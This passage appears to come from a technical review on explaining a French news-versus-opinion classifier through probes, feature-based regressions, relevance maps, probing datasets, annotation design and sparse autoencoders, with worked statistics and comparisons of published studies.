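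This finding is about groups of sentences, and it is weaker evidence about the classifier's decisions than it may seem. The pattern also appeared in BERT before fine-tuning, where it was if anything stronger. At that stage BERT had not yet been trained on native-language labels, so it could not have stored the features for the purpose of predicting them. Some sentences may be easier for BERT to represent, which would help both the probe and the classifier.

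Length offers another explanation, since the correctly classified sentences were longer, by 3 words on average for Spanish and 9 for Telugu. Miaschi and colleagues argue that longer sentences make probing harder, because many features can take a wider range of values. That is true of the depth of a syntactic tree, but many of the 68 features are proportions, which vary less in longer sentences. One extra adjective changes the share of adjectives by 10 points in a sentence of ten words and by 5 in a sentence of twenty, so a probe's typical error should shrink with length. Miaschi and colleagues also checked how well length alone predicts the features, and it did slightly better for the incorrect sentences. This doesn't rule out length as the explanation, because the features still vary by different amounts in the two groups. Comparing correct and incorrect sentences of equal length would be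 a better test.

A result of this kind could at most warn the editor that the classifier may be more likely to mislabel a column when probes misread many of its features. It would not explain why the classifier chose the label.

### Probes in an authorship classifier

In *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) tried probing as a way to explain a classifier to philologists and historians. They fine-tuned a Latin RoBERTa to attribute passages of medieval prose to one of five authors, including Dante and Boccaccio, and it attributed 97.8% of the test passages correctly. They then trained logistic regressions on the model's internal vectors to detect features that scholars of style have long used.

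Word lengths and function words (*et*, *sed*, *quia* and the like) don't give the probe a single value to predict. Setzu and colleagues therefore recorded how often each length or function word occurred in a passage, grouped similar passages into clusters, and had the probe predict each passage's cluster.

| Feature | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | One of 6 clusters | 48.7% |
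| Function words | One of 6 clusters | 61.7% |
| Sequences of parts of speech | Presence of a given sequence | 82 to 88% |
| Genre | Letters or literary works | 97.9% |

From this, Setzu and colleagues infer that the model relies on syntax, somewhat on function words and hardly on word lengths. They hope such results can show a scholar which features a model "leverages and which it avoids", but the probes cannot do so, since they show only which features are decodable. The table is hard to interpret even as a ranking of decodability. Guessing among six equally common clusters would be right 17% of the time, so 48.7% could be a respectable result. A score of 85% could be poor if most passages lack the sequence in question. The published results include no majority-class baseline.

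The genre probe has a more specific problem, which is that knowing who wrote a passage can be enough to know its genre. Of the five authors, Pier della Vigna appears only in the collection of letters, and Benvenuto da Imola and Pietro Alighieri appear only in the literary one. A model trained to separate authors could therefore give a genre probe high accuracy without representing genre as such, just as a pronoun probe can rely on the difference between news and opinion. Setzu and colleagues rightly worry that their model might exploit genre instead of style. They could test this by probing for genre among passages by Dante alone, or by Boccaccio alone, since each wrote in both genres.

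### A correct answer that the model does not give

Setzu and colleagues treat decodable features as features the model uses. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, found a case where the two differ. They fine-tuned a large BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on this task often learn shortcuts, for example that a sentence follows if all its words occur in the other one. This shortcut works for many ordinary pairs but fails on "The teacher was asked by the pupil", which doesn't imply "The teacher asked the pupil".

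To measure reliance on the shortcuts, they used ordinary pairs and a second set, HANS, in which the shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. They trained separate logistic regressions on the two sets to predict the correct answer from the first token's vector in layer 23 of 24.

| Training examples for BERT | Probe on ordinary pairs | Probe on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% |
| 1,000 ordinary | 71% | 70% |
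| 8,000 ordinary | 73% | 58% |
| 16,000 ordinary | 86% | 72% |
| 8,000 ordinary and 8,000 from HANS | 83% | 83% |

After the model was trained on 16,000 ordinary sentence pairs, its answers on HANS were no better than chance, but the probe was right 72% of the time. The embedding contained information about the correct answer that the model did not use. A reader of an explanation based on the probe would learn that the embedding indicates the correct relation between the two sentences, but not that the model was relying on a shortcut.

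The gap is probably smaller than the 72% suggests. The probe learned from labelled HANS examples, which this version of BERT had never seen, so some of its accuracy may come from those labels rather than from BERT. A second probe, which used no labels and only looked for a direction in which a statement and its denial get opposite answers, stayed close to chance on HANS. It is also unclear whether training added the information. The probe already reached 68% on HANS after only 100 training examples, and the dip to 58% at 8,000 examples remains unexplained. The probe also read layer 23, so some of the information could still be lost before it reaches the classification head.

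A relevance map would also be poor at revealing this model's shortcut. The shortcut is a relation between two sentences, and a map could at best darken *teacher*, *pupil* and *asked* in both. A model that correctly represented who asked whom might well produce the same shading. A probe for word overlap, followed by a test of whether the model uses that overlap, would be better suited to this shortcut, but someone would have to suspect the shortcut before probing for it.

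### Replacing the network with a classifier built on features

All these difficulties come from using one system to explain another. A newspaper could avoid them by using a classifier whose only inputs are linguistic features. Bogaert and colleagues trained such a classifier, a logistic regression with 19 features, on the RTBF articles. Most of the features are shares of certain words or marks, such as adjectives, verbs, first-person words, relative pronouns, negations, numbers, quotation marks and expressive punctuation. Two features, average word length and vocabulary variety, describe the article as a whole.

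They then added nine features that the relevance maps had suggested. Six measure the shares of quoting verbs, verbs of thought, passive verbs, discourse markers, time expressions that depend on the moment of writing (such as *aujourd'hui*) and those that don't. The other three measure how concrete, familiar and easy to picture the words are on average. The next table compares both versions with the best CamemBERT. It also includes a later comparison from *Automated text classification of opinion vs. news French press articles* (Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon, 2024), which trained on four Belgian news outlets and tested on these and on four from Quebec.

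| Classifier | Sources used in training | New sources | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features, RTBF then *Le Soir* | 88.9% | 76.8% | 12.1 |
| 28 features, RTBF then *Le Soir* | 89.6% | 80.6% | 9.0 |
| CamemBERT (best), RTBF then *Le Soir* | 96.6% | 90.5% | 6.1 |
| 32 features, Belgium then Quebec | 84.3% | 80.4% | 3.9 |
| CamemBERT, Belgium then Quebec | 93.9% | 88.0% | 5.9 |

The nine new features made no significant difference on the RTBF articles. On *Le Soir* they added 3.8 points, which is significant even by the textbook formula for two separate samples (z is about 2.1). The features were chosen using maps of the RTBF test articles, which could have slightly inflated the RTBF result, but the *Le Soir* articles played no part in the choice. So the maps contained information about the two genres that applies beyond the RTBF articles. The experiment had no control, such as nine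 features picked by a linguist who had not seen the maps. It also shows only that the nine features help a different classifier, not that CamemBERT uses them.

Escouflaire and colleagues note that their feature-based model lost less accuracy in Quebec than CamemBERT did, and suggest that it transfers slightly better because it relies on more universal markers of opinion. In the *Le Soir* results, however, the feature-based models lost more. The two drops in Quebec also differ by only 2 points, which is small for test sets of 1,000 articles. It seems safer to conclude that training on four outlets helped the feature-based model and that CamemBERT was more accurate everywhere.

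### What the coefficients explain

The regression is less accurate, but its coefficients show exactly how it reaches each decision. Each feature adds its value times its coefficient to the score, and the model labels a text as opinion if the total is positive. In the 32-feature model of Escouflaire and colleagues, question marks (0.737) and exclamation marks (0.731) count most towards opinion. Words that are easy to picture (−0.811), absolute time markers such as "Tuesday" (−0.771), quoting verbs (−0.696) and quotation marks (−0.646) count most towards news.

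A feature-based explanation can also include the effect of a feature's absence. For example, if quotation marks have an average value of 0.2 (an invented figure), an article that has no quotation marks but is otherwise average scores 0.646 × 0.2 = 0.13 higher than the average article.

First-person pronouns and determiners have a coefficient of −0.048 in the regression, so they count slightly towards *news*, although earlier tests had found them to be good predictors of opinion and CamemBERT's maps give them high relevance in opinion articles. This may be because a coefficient describes a feature's effect when the other 31 stay fixed, and a columnist who writes *je* probably also uses question marks and addresses the reader as *vous*, which already count towards opinion. Another possible explanation is that the regression also counts the *je* of a minister quoted in a dispatch. Escouflaire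 and colleagues propose treating quoted text separately for this sort of reason. Either way, anyone who used the regression as a stand-in for CamemBERT would give the editor a misleading account of first-person pronouns.

The pronoun *on* ("one" or "we") opens two sentences of the budget passage, but anyone can see from the model that its coefficient is 0.001, which gives it practically no weight in the decision. This is also surprising, because journalism students often marked *on* as a sign of subjectivity in an earlier experiment.

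Bogaert and colleagues also turned the features back into shaded words, which is how they produced the second version of the budget passage. In their linguistic attention map, word i receives from feature j

Aᵢⱼ = (wᵢⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ) Tⱼ

if the coefficient Tⱼ favours the predicted class, and 0 otherwise. For a simple category such as adjectives, the fraction is 1/n for each of the n adjectives in the text. A word's total is the sum over all features.

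Under the published coefficients of the 32-feature model, the only ellipsis in the budget passage, treated here as a complete text, gets the full 0.264 of its feature. The five adjectives (*étonnant*, *affligeante*, *bonne*, *belge* and *dernier*) share 0.214, so each gets 0.043. The ellipsis is about six times as dark as *affligeante*, unless other features also pick out that adjective. If *affligeante* were the only adjective, it would get all 0.214. The number 15 stays white because numbers count towards news, so the reader can't tell that anything counted against the label.

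A feature's total on the map is always Tⱼ, whether the text contains one adjective or fifty, but its actual contribution to the score grows with the adjectives' share of the text. Like relevance maps, these maps cannot show whole-text features or absences. A list of each feature's value multiplied by its coefficient has none of these defects, so converting it into shading loses much of the advantage of a transparent classifier.

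### Errors and new sources

The regression is transparent, so its mistakes are easy to diagnose. Escouflaire and colleagues describe a Belgian opinion piece about starting the school year in August, which the feature-based model labelled as news. The piece mentions several months, contains many numbers, and has quotation marks around *dégueulasse* ("disgusting"), the word children might use for losing their holidays. The regression treats these quotation marks like those around a minister's statement. CamemBERT labelled the piece correctly, perhaps because it can distinguish the two uses.

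Both models labelled a news report on border rules as opinion. Its frequent question marks and exclamation marks misled the regression, and Escouflaire and colleagues think they probably misled CamemBERT too. This is a reasonable guess, but two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Replacing the marks with full stops and running CamemBERT again could quickly test this.

A feature-based model also becomes hard to understand when it has many features. Setzu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to judge whether two passages have the same author, using 1,000 sequences of two or three characters as features. The strongest feature was the difference in how often the passages contain *ae*, which makes sense because medieval writers were replacing that spelling with *e*. But when they explained four individual decisions with the ten most extreme features, many of the values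 were zero and the rest did not fit the labels consistently. The decisions depended on many small contributions, so a short list was misleading even though every coefficient was public.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 features, such as vocabulary variety, readability and repetition, to separate human from machine writing. It reports F1 scores of 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, competitive with the leading systems. Even with this manageable number of features, performance fell substantially on kinds of text, or output from text generators, that a classifier had not seen in training.

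They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, to see which features the classifiers relied on. The most influential features differed markedly between the two benchmarks, and those that worked best on familiar texts were also the most sensitive to changes in subject, formatting and length. The classifiers had evidently learned a good deal that was specific to these collections of texts, much as CamemBERT picked up the truncated endings in the first version of the RTBF corpus. But a feature-based classifier's features have names, so a researcher can notice the problem by comparing them across datasets.

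## What datasets of linguistic features are needed

Many of the features an editor would find most informative, such as irony, need human labels, and the labelled articles have to suit the classifier. Researchers built most existing datasets for other purposes.

### Labels for whole articles from the same press

A label should describe the part of the article that the classifier reads, up to 512 tokens. Many tools label single sentences, and combining their labels can magnify small errors. Suppose a tool wrongly finds reported speech in 2% of the sentences that have none, and its errors are independent. An article of 20 sentences without reported speech then has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of being wrongly labeled "contains reported speech". The share of sentences with reported speech is a safer label, because false alarms raise it by only about two percentage points on average.

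The texts should come from the kind of source the classifier handles. French novels often mark speech with a dash at the start of a line, while dispatches use quotation marks and a verb like *précise*. A probe trained on novels could do badly on dispatches even if the embedding contains the information. The sentiment probe had a similar problem, since it partly detected film reviews.

Since labelling is expensive, the features should have some known connection to the task. Bogaert and colleagues start from journalism research, particularly Tuchman's 1972 account of objectivity as a "strategic ritual", a set of techniques journalists use to appear neutral. Reporters learn to avoid figurative language, so it is a good candidate even though it is hard to count. Earlier classification experiments also suggest features. Krüger and colleagues tested 28 on American newspapers in 2017, and a later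 French study tested 30 and kept the 19 that the RTBF regression used. *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts* (Icard, Claveau and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that French news articles contain more named entities, such as dates and percentages, than opinion articles do.

If we measured every feature a program can measure and kept those that differ between the genres, we would probably keep some false positives. At the usual 5% significance level, about six of 124 features unrelated to genre would seem to differ by chance.

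### Separating the feature from the genre

The dataset needs both opinion and news articles with and without the feature, to stop a probe from predicting the feature from the genre. The table shows how 1,000 articles, half of each genre, would divide for a feature found in 80% of opinion articles and 20% of news articles. In the crossed design, the researcher selects equal numbers of articles for each combination of genre and feature presence. The margins are for a probe with 80% accuracy, tested on all 1,000 articles.

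| Articles | Natural sampling | 95% margin, in points | Crossed design | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, with the feature | 400 | 3.9 | 250 | 5.0 |
| Opinion, without | 100 | 7.8 | 250 | 5.0 |
| News, with | 100 | 7.8 | 250 | 5.0 |
| News, without | 400 | 3.9 | 250 | 5.0 |

Guessing from the genre whether an article contains pronouns is right for 80% of the natural sample but only 50% of the crossed one, so a probe trained on the crossed articles gains nothing by learning the genre, and its accuracy needs no correction for genre. The crossed design also gives more precise results for columns without pronouns and news reports with them, which show whether a probe detects pronouns at all. A natural sample would need about 1,560 articles to estimate accuracy within a genre equally well, with the same weight given to articles with and without pronouns.

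The margins come from the formula

margin = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of test articles. For an accuracy of 80%, the margin is 2.5 points with 1,000 articles and 0.8 with 10,000. A thousand are enough to show that a probe beats a baseline by ten points, but not to rank two features whose probes differ by one.

Rare combinations limit the size of a crossed dataset. If only 20% of columns lack first-person pronouns, finding 250 of them means searching 1,250 columns. The 5,000 columns in the RTBF corpus would contain about 1,000 such columns, so a crossed dataset could have at most 4,000 articles for training and testing combined.

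Finding a balanced set of articles takes almost no effort if the feature is pronouns. If it is irony, annotators would have to read all 2,500 articles to find a balanced set of 1,000, and discarding the other 1,500 would be wasteful. The researcher can instead keep all 2,500 and give articles in rare combinations more weight in training, so that the four combinations count equally.

The crossed design has two other drawbacks. Its articles are less typical, because a news report with *je* usually quotes someone and a column without it may be unusually formal. The probe's outputs also no longer match the real frequencies. Suppose the embedding clearly shows the genre and the probe outputs 0.60, which is odds of 1.5. Among real columns, where the feature is present four times as often as it is absent, the odds become 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of 0.86. Among real news reports, they become 1.5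 / 4 = 0.375, a probability of 0.27.

A dataset also cannot balance every feature at once, because ten yes/no features and the genre have 2,048 combinations, more than the number of articles in the example. It makes more sense to balance each feature separately against genre and one or two obvious confounders, such as length, and to handle the rest with conditional probing.

### Existing probing benchmarks

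The best-known probing datasets are the ten sentence tasks that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. Each has 100,000 English sentences for training, 10,000 for choosing settings and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers in every class. Some tasks cover surface features (sentence length, or which of 1,000 words the sentence contains), others cover syntax, and others cover properties such as the tense of the main verb. The team also controlled for rival explanations. For example, long sentences tend to have deep syntactic trees, so the team sampled sentences in a way that removed this correlation.

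Even so, a probe can do well on the tense task without finding the main verb. No verb form that determines the label occurs in both the training and test sentences, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising verbs. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, so the probe can do well by detecting the most common tense. Similarly, if nearly every press article with a quoting verb also had quotation marks, a probe for quoting verbs could do well by detecting the quotation marks.

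The larger problem for a classifier of French press texts is that the dataset's texts are single sentences of 5 to 28 words from English books. They also have no genre labels, so it is impossible to check whether a feature varies within each genre.

*Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, is a much broader benchmark of 208 English datasets for 66 linguistic phenomena. It was needed because the 274 probing studies they reviewed covered 289 tasks and 161 language models, but tested only three of the models on more than a fifth of the tasks. The benchmark has 75 tasks on syntax, 67 on semantics, 28 on discourse, and 19 each on morphology and reasoning, according to *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), which uses a shortened version.

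Holmes follows much of the procedure that a proxy explanation needs. It applies linear probes to the last layer, repeats them with five seeds and compares them with control tasks. However, the probes take as input the vectors of particular words or an average over several words, while the news and opinion classifier uses only the first token's vector. Some of the phenomena in Holmes, including negation, speculation and rhetorical structure, could well matter for opinion writing, but someone would have to label them in French articles.

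Discourse features deserve attention because current probes handle them badly. *Probing for Compositionality in LLMs*, Marro's review of 21 studies, found F1 scores above 0.90 for features such as named entities and the parts of a sentence. Scores were between 0.70 and 0.90 for figures of speech, below 0.70 for speech acts, and below 0.60 for the large-scale structure of a discourse. Marro considers such negative results more informative than positive ones, since they suggest that the model does not compute the property. That seems too strong when the labels are doubtful. A probe for irony may fail because CamemBERT's embedding contains no information about irony or because the annotators disagreed about what irony is.

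### Profiling tools, minimal pairs and lexicons

A researcher can run an automatic profiler on the classifier's own articles, which avoids the problem of foreign texts. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) uses Profiling-UD, which parses a text and computes 124 features in nine groups. The features include average word length, the shares of 17 parts of speech, verb tenses and persons, the depth of syntactic trees and the use of subordinate clauses. The parses follow Universal Dependencies, a common scheme for annotating grammar across languages. Profiling-UD could compute all 124 features for the RTBF articles without human labelling, but they do not include irony, reported speech or the difference between an evaluative and a neutral adjective.

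A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect. BLiMP, the best-known English set, covers 12 phenomena with pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) has more than 128,000 such pairs in 101 languages, generated from parsed texts, all about agreement between a verb or participle and its subject. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages for words like *anymore*, which normally need a negation or a similar context. French is not included. *BLiMPPI* required languages with a stable system of negation, and it mentions French, where *ne … pas* is giving way to plain *pas*, as an unstable one. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) does cover French. Its 1,761 pairs come from the language advice of Quebec's Office québécois de la langue française, so it partly tests what the office considers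 correct.

These sets are nearly useless for explaining a genre classifier, whatever their size. In edited articles almost every verb agrees with its subject, in columns and dispatches alike, so agreement errors cannot distinguish the two genres. An exchange test needs pairs in which both texts are acceptable, such as a column with *je* and the same column without it. CausalGym is a better model because its pairs have this form. Arora and colleagues took suites of fewer than 50 sentence sets each and recombined their parts to get 400 training and 100 test pairs per task. This method would not work for whole columns because their parts are not interchangeable.

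A language model could write the variants instead. Motger and colleagues had Qwen3, an open-weight model, paraphrase definitions to change one chosen property while preserving the meaning, and obtained 9,000 variants of 100 prompts. Anyone who tried this with columns would need to run a profiler on both versions, because removing *je* might also lengthen the sentences or add passive verbs, and the exchange test would then measure the combined effect of these changes.

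The resource closest to the French task is VAGO, a lexicon-based program that Icard and colleagues developed to measure vagueness and subjectivity. In 2023 its lexicon had 1,640 French and English terms. For 1,570 of them, mainly adjectives like *beau* and *intelligent*, whether the term applies depends on several criteria at once. VAGO scores a sentence's subjectivity as the number of subjective terms divided by the number of words. "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient" has two subjective adjectives in seven words, so it scores about 0.29. For an article, VAGO gives the share of sentences that score above zero.

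Icard and colleagues tested VAGO on almost 11,000 French press articles, and the satirical articles scored significantly higher for subjectivity than the regular ones. VAGO is the only resource here that can label whole press articles in the right language for a feature related to the task.

| Resource | Size | Languages | Unit | Main gap for the press classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence tasks of Conneau and colleagues | 10 tasks, 120,000 sentences each | English | Sentence | Short sentences from books |
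| Holmes, by Waldis and colleagues | 208 datasets | English | Word, span or sentence | No French press articles |
| Profiling-UD, used by Motger and colleagues | 124 features for any number of texts | Those with a suitable parser | Any text | Little on meaning or tone |
| MultiBLiMP, by Jumelet and colleagues | Over 128,000 pairs | 101 | Sentence pair | Agreement only |
| BLiMPPI, by Güven and colleagues | 12,866 pairs | 33, without French | Sentence pair | One rare phenomenon |
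| *QFrBLiMP* | 1,761 pairs | Quebec French | Sentence pair | Correctness, which hardly varies in edited articles |
| VAGO, by Icard and colleagues | 1,640 terms | French and English | Any text | Limited use of context |

### Who should label the texts

A word search is best for features defined by a closed list of words. Parsers can handle more abstract features but make more mistakes. A creator of the ten sentence tasks checked 200 test sentences for each task that relied on a parser. The automatic labels were right for 84% of sentences in the two syntactic tasks, 85% for tense, 88% for whether the subject was singular or plural, and 86.5% for whether the object was. The parser dates from 2017, and current ones may well do better, but a researcher should still check a few hundred labels by hand for every feature. A 15% error rate in the labels matters much more than the 0.8-point margin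 of error that comes with 10,000 test sentences.

Changing texts automatically also produces wrong labels. For *BLiMPPI*, participants reviewed samples of the pairs in 17 languages, and in 9.6% of 638 judgements they said the pair lacked the intended contrast. For English it was 30%, partly because a word like *any* has several uses, so an altered sentence may still be grammatical. These figures probably overstate the error rate, since a third of each sample was usually made up of the pairs on which models had most strongly preferred the supposedly wrong sentence. The team then corrected or removed the faulty pairs.

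People often disagree when they judge subjective features. Icard and colleagues describe a 2018 survey in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,035 Americans whether ten statements were factual or opinion. For each statement, a majority of between 54% and 80% agreed with Pew's classification. If everyone answered, two randomly chosen participants would give the same answer between 50% and 68% of the time, depending on the statement, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. Only 26% of participants identified all five factual statements.

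These annotators were untrained, and the sentences they judged were politically charged. Annotators with clear guidelines should agree more often about features such as evaluative adjectives, but even the journalism students who labelled RTBF excerpts as news or opinion were unanimous on only 16 of 60. When annotators still disagree, for example about irony, the share who find an article ironic is a better label than the majority vote. A probe can predict that share, so a column that half the annotators find ironic can be labelled 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

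Language models can label thousands of articles in an afternoon, and recent ones handle grammar well. In *BLiMPPI*, the open-weight Gemma-3-27B assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence in 99% of the English pairs and 96% of the Dutch ones. But this is a different skill from naming the property that makes a sentence correct. Waldis and colleagues found that prompting models about linguistic phenomena gave unreliable results, although the models they tested are now several generations old.

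Motger and colleagues' experiment provides newer evidence that instructions matter. They asked five open-weight models to classify 625 software requirements as functional or non-functional, and changed only the wording of the two definitions. Linguistic features of the definitions, such as word length and the number of conjunctions, predicted about 40% of the variance in the models' performance. Classifying requirements is very different from identifying irony or reported speech, so we can't infer from this how accurate the labels for press articles would be. But the result suggests that anyone using a language model as an annotator should try several wordings of the definition.

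They should also compare a sample of the language model's labels with human labels, separately for columns and news reports. A language model can recognise a column as easily as CamemBERT can, and might label it ironic because columns often are. Overall agreement of 90% could then hide errors that depend on genre, and a probe trained on these labels would learn genre again, even in a crossed design.

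### How a probe learns a rule's errors

Random labelling errors mostly lower a probe's score. Systematic errors are worse because a probe can learn them.

VAGO makes a systematic error with superlatives. On the ten statements from the Pew survey, it classified all five opinions correctly but misclassified three of the five factual statements as opinions. One contained *significant*, which people might reasonably dispute. The other two said that American health care costs were the "highest" in the developed world and that certain programmes made up the "largest" part of the federal budget. VAGO treats *high* and *large* as subjective and had no rule to exempt their superlatives. A probe trained on its labels could learn to treat *le taux le plus élevé* ("the highest rate") in a report on unemployment as a sign of subjectivity.

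Testing the probe on more of the rule's labels would not reveal this. Suppose a rule mislabels 150 of 1,000 test articles, 100 because of superlatives and 50 at random.

| Probe | Agrees with the rule | Is actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule, including its error with superlatives | 95% | 90% |
| Detects subjectivity perfectly | 85% | 100% |

When a parser supplies the labels, a probe that has learned some of the parser's errors can score higher than a more accurate probe. Conneau and colleagues treat the share of correct parser labels as an upper bound on performance, but such a probe could exceed it.

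Icard and colleagues trained a large RoBERTa model on 85,000 sentences to reproduce VAGO's rule-based scores. On 21,000 new sentences, it explained 86% of the variance in VAGO's subjectivity scores, though this doesn't measure agreement with readers. A linear probe on CamemBERT's embeddings would probably match VAGO less closely, because the RoBERTa model was trained specifically for this task.

In the sentences where the two systems differed most, the copy gave weight to words outside VAGO's lexicon. These included the subjective adjective *ringard* ("tacky"), but also *sabbatique* ("sabbatical"), which is not subjective. So when a probe and its rule disagree, either one may be wrong.

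The remedy is to train on the rule's labels, which are plentiful, and test on human ones. The human-labelled articles should include enough cases where the rule is likely to fail, such as statistical reports full of superlatives. A random sample might contain too few of these to affect the test results.

### Finding features without labels

A researcher can also look for groups or directions in the embeddings and work out afterwards what they represent. This saves labelling at the start and can reveal features nobody thought of. For example, articles that break off in mid-sentence were a real clue in the first RTBF corpus, but no one would have thought to label them.

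In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) group a film-review classifier's vectors from the training texts into 400 clusters. For a new review, they find the most influential token and assign its vector to a cluster. In the last layer, the most influential token is usually the first one, so the explanation consists of other reviews with similar embeddings, and ChatGPT describes what they have in common. Four annotators judged 50 explanations and mostly found the clusters relevant and helpful. They gave ChatGPT's descriptions mixed ratings, and the descriptions helped mainly when the classifier was right.

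Clusters also tend to follow whatever varies most. In the fine-tuned news and opinion classifier, what varies most is the classifier's decision, so many clusters might differ only in how strongly their articles resemble opinion. In CausalGym, directions found by clustering had less effect than those found by probes.

Sparse autoencoders try to separate an embedding into many features at once. An encoder converts the embedding h into a long list of activations z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding as

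ĥ = b + Dz

where each column of D is the direction of one feature and b is a constant. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic. It has 6,144 features, and only eight of them can be active for each token. One responds to sports statistics.

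To help users decide where to start among so many features, Kerrigan and colleagues rank them by how the classifier labels the articles that activate them. If a feature is active in 800 articles and the classifier labels 760 of them as sports, it scores 95% for sports. The ranking can also show which features are common in misclassified articles. But a high score shows only that the feature and the label occur together. Five doctoral students who tried the tool generally liked it, but some complained that certain features had no clear meaning or did not respond to test sentences as expected.

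Applying this to the news and opinion classifier would require far more articles than the RTBF training set contains, because each article supplies only one example, the first token's vector. An autoencoder of the same size has about 9.4 million weights, while the embeddings of 8,000 articles contain only 6.1 million numbers. The extra articles would not need labels, so a newspaper's archive might be enough.

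### Sparse features compared with ordinary probes

When the feature is known in advance, ordinary probes have usually done at least as well as probes trained on sparse autoencoder features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes/no datasets, including one on whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They trained the ordinary probes on the internal vectors of Gemma-2-9B, using five standard methods, and the autoencoder probes on up to 128 features. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. The autoencoder probes were chosen on 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test result.

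They had expected the autoencoder probes to have an advantage in harder conditions, since a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They tried as few as two training examples, classes of very unequal size, and random errors in up to half the labels, and found no consistent gain. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression.

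Other studies report better results for autoencoders, but weak baselines may partly explain the difference. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that one favourable comparison used ordinary probes that read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave their ordinary probes a combination of all the tokens' vectors, much of the apparent advantage of similarly combined autoencoder features disappeared.

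*Position* (2025) argues that such results concern known concepts and that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown ones. Discovery seems the most sensible use of them here. For example, an autoencoder might reveal a feature that responds to truncated endings, and the researcher could then label articles for truncation and train an ordinary probe.

### Naming and checking discovered features

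A discovered feature starts out as a number, such as feature 2,317, and a person or language model has to name it. The texts that activate it most strongly are a poor basis for a name because they include no counterexamples. A feature whose top ten texts all contain *affligeante* might represent that word, evaluative adjectives, scorn, or complaints about the government. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore consider the evidence for a name weak if it consists only of selected examples. The evidence is stronger if the name predicts activation in new texts, and stronger still if those texts include near misses. They also cite a study in which autoencoders on networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those on trained networks, so a good average score does not prove that the features reflect anything the model learned.

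Missing activations are also hard to interpret. Autoencoders can split one concept among several features, and a specialised feature can take over some of the cases a general one would cover. A feature for evaluative adjectives might not activate on *affligeante* because a feature for scorn covers it. An explanation that included "no evaluative adjectives" on this basis would be false.

Finding such gaps requires labels. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) fits an autoencoder to a fine-tuned classifier and focuses on precision, the share of a concept's activations that fit its name. Without labels, one cannot measure recall, the share of texts with the named property that activate the concept.

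A feature with a reliable name still has to pass a test of use. Since the autoencoder never rebuilds an embedding exactly, feeding the rebuilt version to the head would mix the effect of the feature with that of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

If the feature's activation is 3 and its direction begins (0.2, −0.1), setting the activation to 0 changes the first two numbers of the embedding by −0.6 and +0.3. The researcher then checks whether the opinion score falls, as in the exchange test. But before naming the feature "scornful adjectives", the researcher needs columns with and without such adjectives, and news reports with and without them.
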